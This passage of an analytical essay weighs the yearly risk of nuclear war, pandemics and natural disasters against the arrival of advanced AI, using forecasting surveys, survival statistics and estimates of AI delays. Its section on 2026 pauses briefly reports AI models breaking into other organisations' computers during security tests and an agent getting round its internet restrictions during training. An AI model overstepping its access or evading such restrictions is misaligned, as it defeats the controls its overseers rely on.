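Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for questions about dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would say. They also gave prizes for well-argued reasons, hoping that participants would persuade one another, but few did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion the experts were still more pessimistic than the superforecasters, and neither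 group had changed the other's views much.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000, which is close to literal extinction. The organisers handled pathogens separately because they feared that detailed discussion might give somebody dangerous ideas. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that participants answered the pathogen questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without writing down their reasons. Only seven biorisk experts completed the second survey.

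The table gives the medians for causes other than AI. The figures for pathogens come from Williams, those for nuclear weapons from the institute, and those for other natural disasters from a post the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. The last column divides the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure to estimate roughly how often each group expected such a catastrophe to kill nearly everyone.

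| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
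| Natural pathogens | Biorisk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Other natural disasters | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

The superforecasters' four causes add up to about 6% for catastrophe and 0.09% for extinction. Subtracting their AI medians (2.13% and 0.38%) from their separate forecasts for all causes together (9.05% and 1%) gives about 7% for catastrophe, close to the first figure, but 0.6% for extinction, about seven times the first figure. Medians of separate questions need not add up, and the forecasters may have allowed for causes that nobody had listed, though it would be odd to think those causes several times more dangerous than nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids combined. Spread over the 78 years to 2100, the two extinction figures imply a hazard of about 0.001% or 0.008% a year.

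The experts were more worried. Adding the nuclear and biorisk experts' medians gives about 12% for catastrophe and 1.6% for extinction, or 0.16% and 0.02% a year. But these experts were not typical of their fields. According to the full report, as quoted in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously, against 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter adds that about half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts willing to spend months debating these risks may be those who find such disasters easiest to imagine.

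A constant yearly hazard does not fit all these forecasts well. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction through nuclear weapons at 0.001% by 2030 and 0.074% by 2100, which implies a yearly rate about ten times higher after 2050 than in the 2020s. The yearly rate implied by their forecasts of nuclear catastrophe showed no such rise. They may have expected arsenals to become deadlier, or they may have found it hard to choose between such small numbers. If the rise is real, advanced AI that arrived early would come before most of the danger, and an average over the century would overstate the yearly hazard before then.

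### Newer estimates, and the events of 2026

In the largest survey of nuclear experts, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. The typical participant spent nine hours on the study's two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words.

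The superforecasters' answer is hard to reconcile with the one from the tournament. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 4% chance by 2100 to a nuclear catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, which is also about 0.05% a year. That catastrophe would kill about 80 times as many people as the event in the later survey, so it should be much less likely. The groups differed and answered two years apart, but their similar estimates suggest that forecasters do not adjust their numbers much for the size of the disaster.

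Individual forecasts vary far more than the medians do. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon during the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

Several signs suggest that the danger of war has grown since the 2024 survey. Bunn lists the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 as the first large-scale exchange of air, missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock, which expresses its judgement of global danger, from 89 seconds to midnight to 85. The Bulletin's *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) points to three conflicts involving nuclear-armed states. About 40% of the strategists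 who answered an autumn 2025 survey expected another world war within ten years, according to the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026).

The United Nations found something similar when it surveyed about 1,300 people in government, business, universities and other organisations between February and April 2026. *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that 36% expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76% within seven years. War had risen 16 places since 2024 in the ranking of how soon risks might materialise. The UN's own report says its rankings measure perceptions of risk. A war on that scale also need not be nuclear. None of these sources gives a new estimate of the yearly hazard.

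Williams and colleagues' survey also asked how particular events would change the forecasts, which gives some idea of how far the hazard might have moved. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it, and that an Iranian nuclear weapon would raise it by half. Many other events, including a North Korean nuclear test, did not change the typical forecast. Based on these judgements, a general rise in tension would justify less than doubling the experts' 0.25%.

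The hazard could also fall. The same experts thought six practical policies would together halve the risk. They most favoured a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, though they gave it only a 15% chance of being set up.

The tournament's 2022 figures for engineered pandemics are still useful but puzzling. The biorisk experts' median forecast was zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, lower than the superforecasters' figure, yet they gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two answers, or may have been thinking of routes to extinction that the tournament did not ask about. Many superforecasters doubted the risk because they thought a weapon that cannot be aimed has little value to a government, which has more reliable ways to kill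 people.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The biosecurity outlook* (2026) lists a newer possibility, "mirror life", among its main concerns. These would be organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Mirror life is a reason to raise the estimate for extinction, since it would threaten plants and animals as well as people, but nobody has built such an organism and the size of the increase is guesswork. Pandemics fell out of the UN respondents' top ten risks in every region, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), but that is not evidence that pandemics have become less likely.

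### Would civilisation recover?

Nuclear war could kill far more people through hunger than through explosions. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over two billion people and a war between the United States and Russia over five billion, nearly all by famine.

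Even the larger figure would leave more than a billion people alive, roughly the world's population in 1800. Forecasters in the tournament noted that most targets lie in the northern hemisphere, and that some people live in places nobody would have reason to bomb. Australia and New Zealand grow much more food than they eat, and the ocean around New Zealand would moderate the cold there. Denkenberger and Pearce, who study food supplies after disasters, have proposed foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead trees.

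The amount of soot is also disputed. Modellers have to assume how many weapons explode, where and in what season, and how closely soot from burning cities would behave like volcanic particles. Some of the tournament's forecasters thought a regional war could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would cause one. Some also suspected that disarmament campaigners had been drawn to the more frightening results, though they could not tell whether the models had led people to campaign or the other way round.

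Even survivors of the worst case would have advantages that earlier societies lacked. They would inherit books, millions of tonnes of refined metal in the ruins, and seeds and livestock that took thousands of years to breed. They would also know that engines, vaccines and electricity were possible. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, and the survivors would probably have that long to try again before another disaster stopped them.

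Recovery might fail because industrial science arose only once. Historians still disagree about why it happened when and where it did, so nobody can be confident that it would happen again. Exhausted fuel could also make it harder to industrialise again, which is Bostrom's worry, mentioned earlier. Britain industrialised using coal that was close to the surface and near water transport. Some large open-cast mines still hold shallow coal, and survivors could smelt with charcoal and draw power from rivers, but these sources may be too slow or too scarce to support growth from a few workshops to an industrial economy.

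Recovery could also fail through a series of setbacks. A small population could lose skills that depend on many specialists, then face a drought or epidemic that a larger one would have survived. Survivors might inherit working weapons as well as books. An engineered pathogen that persisted in animals could keep killing people long after the first outbreak. A continuing threat endangers recovery much more than a single event does, which may partly explain why the biorisk experts thought a third of engineered catastrophes would end in extinction.

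None of this gives a measured probability. Ord said he knew of no solid account of how nuclear war with present arsenals could permanently end civilisation, but he expected the arsenals to grow. The lack of such an account is some evidence that recovery is likely, and it seems reasonable to expect recovery from most catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. The chance that civilisation never recovers must rise steeply as the death toll approaches the whole population.

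A slow recovery also makes the outcome hard to classify. If industry collapsed in 2040 and returned in 2600, the right result for a closing date of 2100 would be "none", because civilisation had not been lost for good, but people alive in 2100 could not know that.

### How much the definition changes the answer

ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, distinguishes extinction from the wider idea of existential risk. The loss of civilisation falls between a global catastrophe and extinction in severity. The next table, which covers only nuclear weapons, shows how far apart those two are. It draws on a list of earlier surveys in Williams and colleagues.

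| Event | Who forecast it | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack | 79 security experts, 2005 | 2.2% |
| Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 0.68% |
| At least ten million deaths | 110 experts, 2024 | 0.25% |
| More deaths than in the Second World War | 50 security experts, 2015 | 0.45% |
| A tenth of humanity dead | About a dozen nuclear experts, 2022 | 0.11% |
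| Fewer than 5,000 people left | The same, 2022 | 0.007% |

The hazard falls by a factor of about 300 from the top row to the bottom. Differences in people and dates explain some of that fall, and also why the fourth row is out of line with the third. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because the same group answered both questions. The hazard falls by a factor of about 15 between them, and by a factor of over 50 for the superforecasters.

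The yearly chance of losing civilisation is the yearly chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that civilisation never recovers from it. The tournament's nuclear and biorisk experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.16% a year. If 5% of such catastrophes were permanent, the chance of losing civilisation would be 0.008% a year. If 30% were permanent, it would be about 0.05%. Two people who agree about the chance of war or plague can therefore still differ by a factor of six about the yearly chance of losing civilisation.

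The estimates range from 0.001% a year, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction, to 0.09%, Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe. All are below the 0.2% used in the earlier examples, which is higher even than the experts' estimate for a catastrophe from which the world might recover. If advanced AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving and a median wait of 12 years, a background risk of 0.09% a year gives a 1.5% chance that civilisation is lost first, and 0.001% gives a chance of about one in 5,800. The 0.2% risk gave a 3.3% chance.

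### What humanity's long record shows

All these numbers are opinions, and checking them against events would help. Humanity has survived a long time, so natural disasters that kill everyone cannot be common.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to estimate the highest plausible annual risk of extinction from natural causes. It assumes that our species has existed for 200,000 years. If the risk were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would be 10%, so the true risk is probably lower still. The genus *Homo* is about ten times as old, and the same 10% standard gives a bound of one in 870,000 a year.

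An annual risk of one in 87,000 adds up to about 0.085% between 2026 and 2100. This bound covers every natural cause, even unknown ones, because they would also have been present over the past 200,000 years. Two estimates are consistent with it. The superforecasters' figure for natural disasters other than disease works out at about one in 1.8 million a year, and Ord's is close to one in a million.

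The bound does not cover nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, which did not exist for nearly all of the record. It also applies only to the extinction of the species, and an industrial civilisation might be more fragile than the species. A solar storm able to destroy power grids across several continents would have had little effect on hunter-gatherers, so their survival does not show that such storms are rare, and industrial society has existed for only about 250 years.

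History includes epidemics that were severe but did not end civilisation. Teams in the tournament most often estimated that epidemics killing over 1% of humanity within five years had occurred at a rate of about 0.3% a year, which would mean a chance of more than 20% by 2100. The superforecasters' median for natural pathogens was only 3.6%, because they expected vaccines, antibiotics and better hygiene to prevent most of the outbreaks that the historical rate would imply.

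### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Most forecasters in the tournament took the historical rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, but some counted the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two uses in 77 years. One team wrote that this choice could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. It assumes that, before seeing any evidence, every yearly chance from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next year is then 1 / (n + 2). For 81 years, that is 1/83, or 1.2%.

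After n years without nuclear war, the chance of a further m years without one is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). For the 74 years to 2100, this gives 82/156, or 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of nuclear war. A steady risk of 1.2% a year would give a 59% chance of war. The rule's figure is lower because each further quiet year counts as evidence that the danger is small.

These figures depend partly on the starting assumption that a 90% yearly chance of nuclear war is as plausible as a 1% chance. Another common assumption, from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to chances near 0% and 100% and yields 0.6% for the next year. Neither calculation accounts for deterrence, treaties or the war in Ukraine.

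The quiet years rule out very high hazards. If the yearly chance of losing civilisation had been above about 3.7%, the chance of getting through all 81 years would have been less than 5%. But the quiet years hardly distinguish between the hazards people argue about. The chance of getting through 81 years is 44% if the yearly hazard is 1%, and 99% if it is 0.01%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only a little more than two to one, although the two differ by a factor of 100.

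Near misses provide more information if we can estimate how close each came to war. Bunn cites President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. If he was right, that crisis alone carried as much risk as a 0.5% chance of nuclear war every year for the whole 81 years. Several teams in the tournament found adjustments for near misses very subjective, because they depend on judgments about which incidents count and how likely each was to end in war. Governments may also still be keeping other incidents secret.

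### Gott's formula

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed an even more general method in 1993. Suppose something will last for a certain total time, and that nothing is special about the moment when we happen to observe it. Then there is a 95% chance that we are observing it somewhere in the middle 95% of its life. If only 2.5% of its life has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and if 97.5% has passed, the future is one thirty-ninth as long. So, with 95% confidence,

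past / 39 < future < 39 × past.

For a species 200,000 years old, this gives a future of between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years. By the same reasoning, the chance that a species ends within the next Y years is Y / (its age + Y), which is 0.04% for humanity over the 74 years to 2100.

If industrial civilisation began around 1760, it has lasted 266 years, and the formula gives a 74/340, or about 22%, chance that it will end by 2100. The yearly chance starts at about 0.4%, over 700 times the figure for the species. The two figures differ only because the formula assumes that a shorter past implies a shorter future.

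Gott's formula assumes that our moment is not special, which is often false. It gives a woman of 90 an even chance of living to 180, because it ignores everything that doctors know about ageing. We have no table of life spans for civilisations, which makes the formula more tempting but not more accurate. It also does not distinguish collapse from success, since an industrial civilisation that turned into something different in 2080 would have ended in Gott's sense without having been lost. The formula is most useful as a warning that having lasted 266 years does not justify confidence in the next few hundred.

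### The anthropic shadow

Every argument from past survival faces the objection that nobody could have observed humanity failing to survive. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called this problem the "anthropic shadow" and argued that estimates of rare disasters based on the historical record will understate the likelihood of those that would have prevented observers from existing.

Suppose a thousand planets like Earth each had a 50% chance of a certain type of giant disaster in their past, and that this disaster leaves no observers 90% of the time. About 500 planets escape it, and 50 of the other 500 still have observers afterwards. That makes 550 planets with observers, but observers on only 50 of them, or 9%, find signs of the disaster. A typical scientist would conclude that it is much less common than it is. If the disaster never left any observers, no scientist would find a trace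 of it, however frequent it was.

One can accept the example and still treat survival as some evidence of safety. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner whom 50 expert marksmen all fail to hit. The prisoner could not have observed their success, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, suppose there are a thousand safe planets and a thousand dangerous ones, and half of the dangerous ones lose all their observers. Of the 1,500 planets that still have observers, two-thirds are safe. An observer on one of them should therefore put the probability that their planet is safe at two-thirds, up from a half, as ordinary statistics would recommend.

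The reply is less secure if either all planets are dangerous or all are safe, and we don't know which. Some observers would exist in either case. Some philosophers think that finding oneself alive still favours the safe universe because it contains more observers, while others think it favours neither. They disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, which evidence from fossils and craters can't settle.

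For most of the dangers discussed here, survivorship bias is small because many people would survive the disaster. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave nine-tenths to remember it, so the 81 years without one are real evidence about wars of that kind, with only a slight bias. The bias is large only for disasters that would kill nearly everyone or that would have stopped humans from evolving.

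Scientists can study natural disasters of that size through records that do not depend on our survival, such as impact craters on the Moon. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that their bound was consistent with the life spans of other mammal species and of extinct human relatives. They concluded that survivorship bias was unlikely to affect the bound.

No such comparison exists for human-made disasters, because no other species has nuclear arsenals or gene laboratories. Past survival doesn't help much either, since a war that killed everyone would have left no one to record it. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a small chance of ending that way, our survival is weak evidence of how small that chance was. Estimates of the hazard therefore have to rely mainly on what is known about weapons, governments and disease.

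## Could a lesser disaster or a political decision delay AI?

A war, a crash or a political decision can delay advanced AI for years without ending civilisation. Civilisation faces the background risk in each extra year, so a delay can change which comes first. At 0.09% a year, the figure derived from Ord's estimates, a five-year delay adds about 0.45 percentage points to the chance that civilisation is lost first. That chance was 1.5% for a median wait of 12 years, so the delay raises it by nearly a third.

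Whatever delays AI may also make the years of delay more dangerous. The experts in Williams and colleagues' study expected a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to double the nuclear risk, and an invasion would also delay AI by cutting off most of the world's advanced chips.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The fullest attempt to put numbers on derailment is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. It lists ten things that must all go right and gives each a probability, assuming success in the earlier ones. The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%.

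Their standard is very demanding. The contest asked about AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set human cost at $25 an hour, including robot bodies for physical jobs, and required the machines to be at work on a large scale by 2043. An AI as intelligent as a person that wrote best-selling books and well-cited scientific papers would fail the test if it cost too much to run. It would still count as advanced AI, so the 0.4% is not an estimate of the chance of advanced AI by 2043.

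| What must happen | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
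| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 98% |
| All of these | 0.4% | 41% |

The five technical steps have a combined probability of 1.1% by 2043, and the chance of avoiding all five derailments is 38%. By these estimates, a world otherwise on course for transformative AGI by 2043 would have a 62% chance of missing that date because of a disaster or decision.

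The war figure combines a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 with a 75% chance that such a war would push AGI past the deadline. Most of the 40% comes from the risk of a war over Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed 5% for natural pandemics and 5% for engineered ones. They assumed one great depression every 200 years, or about a 10% chance in 20 years, and thought half of depressions would delay AGI enough to matter. The figures for regulation and for delay caused by AI are guesses. The second covers cases in which an early AGI warns people to stop or itself acts to slow progress. An AI able to do that might already count as advanced AI, in which case the delay would come too late to affect which comes first.

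A derailment here means any delay that pushes AGI past 2042. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if AGI came by then, it would come in the last few years before the deadline, so even a short interruption could be enough. They advised readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment odds substantially. If the risk is spread evenly over 20 years, their figures for war, pandemic and depression imply a 2.5% chance of derailment each year. Someone who expects advanced AI at the end of 2030 would then put the chance that one of the three interrupts progress first at about 10%.

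### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Ten factors of 80% each multiply to about 11%, so a long enough list of requirements can make almost anything look unlikely. A commenter on the forum version of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* objected that the essay treats too many things as separately necessary. Suppose five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average. The chance that all five are above average is one in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is a half, because a high value can make up for a low one. Similarly, very efficient software could make up for expensive chips.

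Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this objection. They agreed that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, and recalled that the forecaster Nate Silver once gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by imagining six stages with even odds at each. Their defence is that each percentage assumes success in the earlier steps. They gave a 46% chance of enough chips and power, for instance, only because they assumed that affordable AGI already existed and was in great demand. The same method gives 41% for 2100, so it does not always produce tiny numbers.

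The defence works better for the technical steps than for the derailments. If factories have produced enough chips by 2043, a war has probably not wrecked them, so the chance of derailment by war should be much lower than 30%. In the essay, this step seems to mean "on course to produce enough chips", and a footnote says that another order might make more sense for some steps. On that reading, the multiplication is valid as long as the 46% excludes the risk of war, but a reader has to check every factor for similar overlaps.

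### Which steps look different now

The cost estimate has held up least well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second, and that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. The forum commenter replied that AI already matched people on many visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computing power this implied. Since then, models have learned to complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours, and ordinary subscribers can buy access to them.

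The essay cited clumsy walking robots, years of broken promises about self-driving cars and the failure to simulate a worm as evidence that the algorithms were missing. Those examples are weak evidence about office work, where METR's time horizons have since grown from minutes to at least 16 hours, so 60% now looks low. The 40% for fast learning is harder to judge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that practice is slow and expensive wherever a computer cannot simulate the task or check the result. Recent progress has been fastest on work a computer can check, which fits their argument, though AI has improved at other work too.

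They also doubted that anyone would raise $100 billion to $1 trillion for a speculative project. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 alone, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times. Robots matter for transformative AGI as the contest defines it, but advanced AI only has to do cognitive work.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone drops the robot step and raises the probabilities of the other technical steps to 90%, 80%, 60% and 80%. These multiply to 35%. The original derailment factors would cut that to 13%, while a 90% chance of avoiding derailment would leave 31%. War and politics account for much more of the remaining doubt once the technology looks achievable.

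### Where the chips come from

Taiwan makes 90% of the world's high-end computer chips, according to Mickle in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. Lawfare reports that it makes virtually all of the most advanced AI chips. The company TSMC dominates production there, and its factories depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine costs about $200 million and travels in 40 freight containers, and ASML had built only about 150 by late 2022.

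A replacement chip factory can cost over $20 billion and take three to five years to start production, according to IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*. Those figures hold only if the builder can find the equipment and skilled staff. AI chips also need fast memory, nearly all of which comes from two South Korean companies and one American one, so new processor factories would not be enough if war spread to Korea.

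Electricity is a less concentrated risk. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, solar and wind plants take about two years to build, plants that burn fuel take four and nuclear plants take ten. They thought a training centre might need as much as 100 gigawatts, a fifth of average US generation, which would be extremely hard to supply in one place. So far, chips seem to be the tighter limit. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, attributed the current shortage to a lack of chips rather than power.

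### What a war over Taiwan would do

An invasion would make TSMC's factories inoperable, according to its then chairman, Mark Liu, whom Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote. He said the factories rely on constant contact with suppliers of materials, parts and software in Europe, Japan and the United States. A blockade could have much the same effect, even if the factories were undamaged.

Most published estimates concern the wider economy. A 2022 industry-commissioned study cited by Tom's Hardware projected that a severe disruption would cut American output by 11%. According to another Tom's Hardware report, a researcher at the body that runs Taiwan's main chip-making park thought that one missile there could cut world output by 6–10%. The Council on Foreign Relations expects a blockade or invasion to cause a global depression and says replacing the lost factories would take years.

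Suppose a war cuts deliveries of new AI chips to a tenth of their previous level for four years, and that installed computing power had been doubling every six months, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes. The installed total would then grow by about 55% over the four years, growth that would normally take less than four months. By this rough calculation, the war would set AI back by over three and a half years if progress in AI kept pace with computing power.

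AI companies could shorten the delay. In Gan's model, half of a laboratory's computing power goes to research that makes models more capable, so a company that gave up everything else could double that share, which would equal six months of growth. Companies could also outbid phone makers for the chips that factories elsewhere still produced. If existing data centres were already enough for advanced AI, the loss of new chips might hardly delay it. But a war might also kill or scatter the engineers who know how to run the factories, or destroy data centres. A delay of three to five years seems a reasonable central guess, though it could be much longer if the war became nuclear.

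### What a financial crash would do

A financial crash would leave existing data centres standing. Their owners might go bankrupt, but somebody could buy the machines cheaply and keep using them. The damage would be slower growth in computing capacity, because investors would pay for fewer new data centres.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to estimate the delay. They point out that METR's time horizons and the computing power used for research both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, computing power drives progress by letting companies train larger models and run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so if computing power grows at half the rate, the time horizon does too.

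As a partial test, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so the differences between them come mainly from computing power. The relation was close to their prediction, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they did not consider the evidence decisive.

Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI able to complete a month-long task half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Spending keeps rising in this scenario, so these delays don't depend on a crash.

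The dates already look too late. They are based on time horizons doubling every seven months, and METR has since measured a much faster rate. Even at seven months, a projection starting from 16 hours in spring 2026 would reach a month of work by early 2028. The model also rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which is evidence against a strict link between compute and progress.

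If AI progress roughly tracks growth in computing power, a crash that halved that growth for four years would delay progress by about two years, and one that stopped it completely for three years would delay progress by three. History suggests that research slows in a depression but does not stop. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that American patent applications fell by more than 40% after the Great Depression began and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. Even so, people went on inventing throughout the 1930s.

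### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their work in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning and a hold on its largest planned training run that lasted until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions during training. The Associated Press reported that the company then said it would pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

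These pauses covered certain kinds of work at certain companies, and the ones with known lengths lasted weeks. Even so, METR's November report found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

An employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for a longer delay, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed gaining an extra year or two. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Evaluators can report what a company is doing, but their presence does not slow its work.

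Governments have shown little interest in slowing AI development. In June the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) found that only money and physical limits constrained the AI race, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the United States and China. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, but they did not agree to a pause. Days later President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

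Governments have held back technologies for decades, including human cloning and biological weapons. But cloning offers no country a decisive advantage over its rivals, whereas many officials believe AI does.

### How much time a pause would buy

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years. They think a global agreement could last for decades. The agreement they propose would ban large training runs and some research, and would keep any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total) in monitored buildings. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

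Gan is slightly more optimistic about a pause by one country. In his model, a rival six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81% of the rival's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but these run out as the gap closes.

Gan is less optimistic about how long a pause by two countries would last. Each side must be able to respond in time if the other secretly resumes work. Chip factories keep running during the pause, so a cheat has more computing power every month and can catch up faster. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but under six after two years. Both sides must therefore spend more on monitoring, until the agreement costs more than it is worth. In his main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement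 from the start. These figures depend on invented national payoffs, so the mechanism is more informative than the exact months.

Because chips keep accumulating during a pause, the pause also delays AI by less than its own length. Gan assumes that the last stretch, from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, would take 18 months at full speed, and that research capacity doubles every year. After a two-year pause at the start of that stretch, researchers would have four times the capacity. His equations imply that the work would then take only about six and a half months, so the pause would delay the result by about a year.

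The most ambitious detailed plan for delaying AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. In the plan's scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group recommends the plan but puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%. The plan would still let AI reach the level of top human experts by 2035 before pausing, so it would delay advanced AI by only about five years.

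The table shows how much risk each delay would add, assuming a background risk of 0.09% a year. It leaves out any danger from AI itself, which is the main reason people propose a delay.

| Event | Likely delay to advanced AI | Added chance of loss first (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses like those of summer 2026 | Weeks | Under 0.01 |
| Two-year pause by the United States and China | 1–2 years | 0.09–0.18 |
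| Crash that halves computing growth for four years | About 2 years | 0.18 |
| War that cuts off Taiwan's chips | 3–5 years | 0.27–0.45, or twice that if war doubles the risk |
| The AI Futures Project's plan | About 5 years | 0.45 |
| Enforced global ban | Decades (30 years assumed) | 2.7 |

Company pauses are too short to affect which comes first. The most plausible delays seem to be those caused by a war, a crash or a limited agreement, which would last one to five years. Only a global ban or a disaster on the scale of nuclear war is likely to hold AI back for decades. Such a ban looks improbable at present, but a 5% chance of a 30-year ban adds as many years of exposure to catastrophe, on average, as a 30% chance of a five-year delay.

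## Does AI itself change the odds that civilisation is lost?

The delays in the last table are based on a background risk of 0.09% a year, however capable AI becomes. But that risk depends partly on AI. Well before it reaches the advanced level, AI could make an epidemic or a war more likely, or help people prevent one. Once it reaches that level, AI could itself end civilisation.

### Pandemics

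The largest study of expert opinion on AI and epidemics is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 during 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. Participants then gave a new forecast for each of 13 capabilities that language models might have by early 2026. If a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%.

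Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. That doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5% a year, because a model can do well on a written test and still be little help to an untrained person doing lab work.

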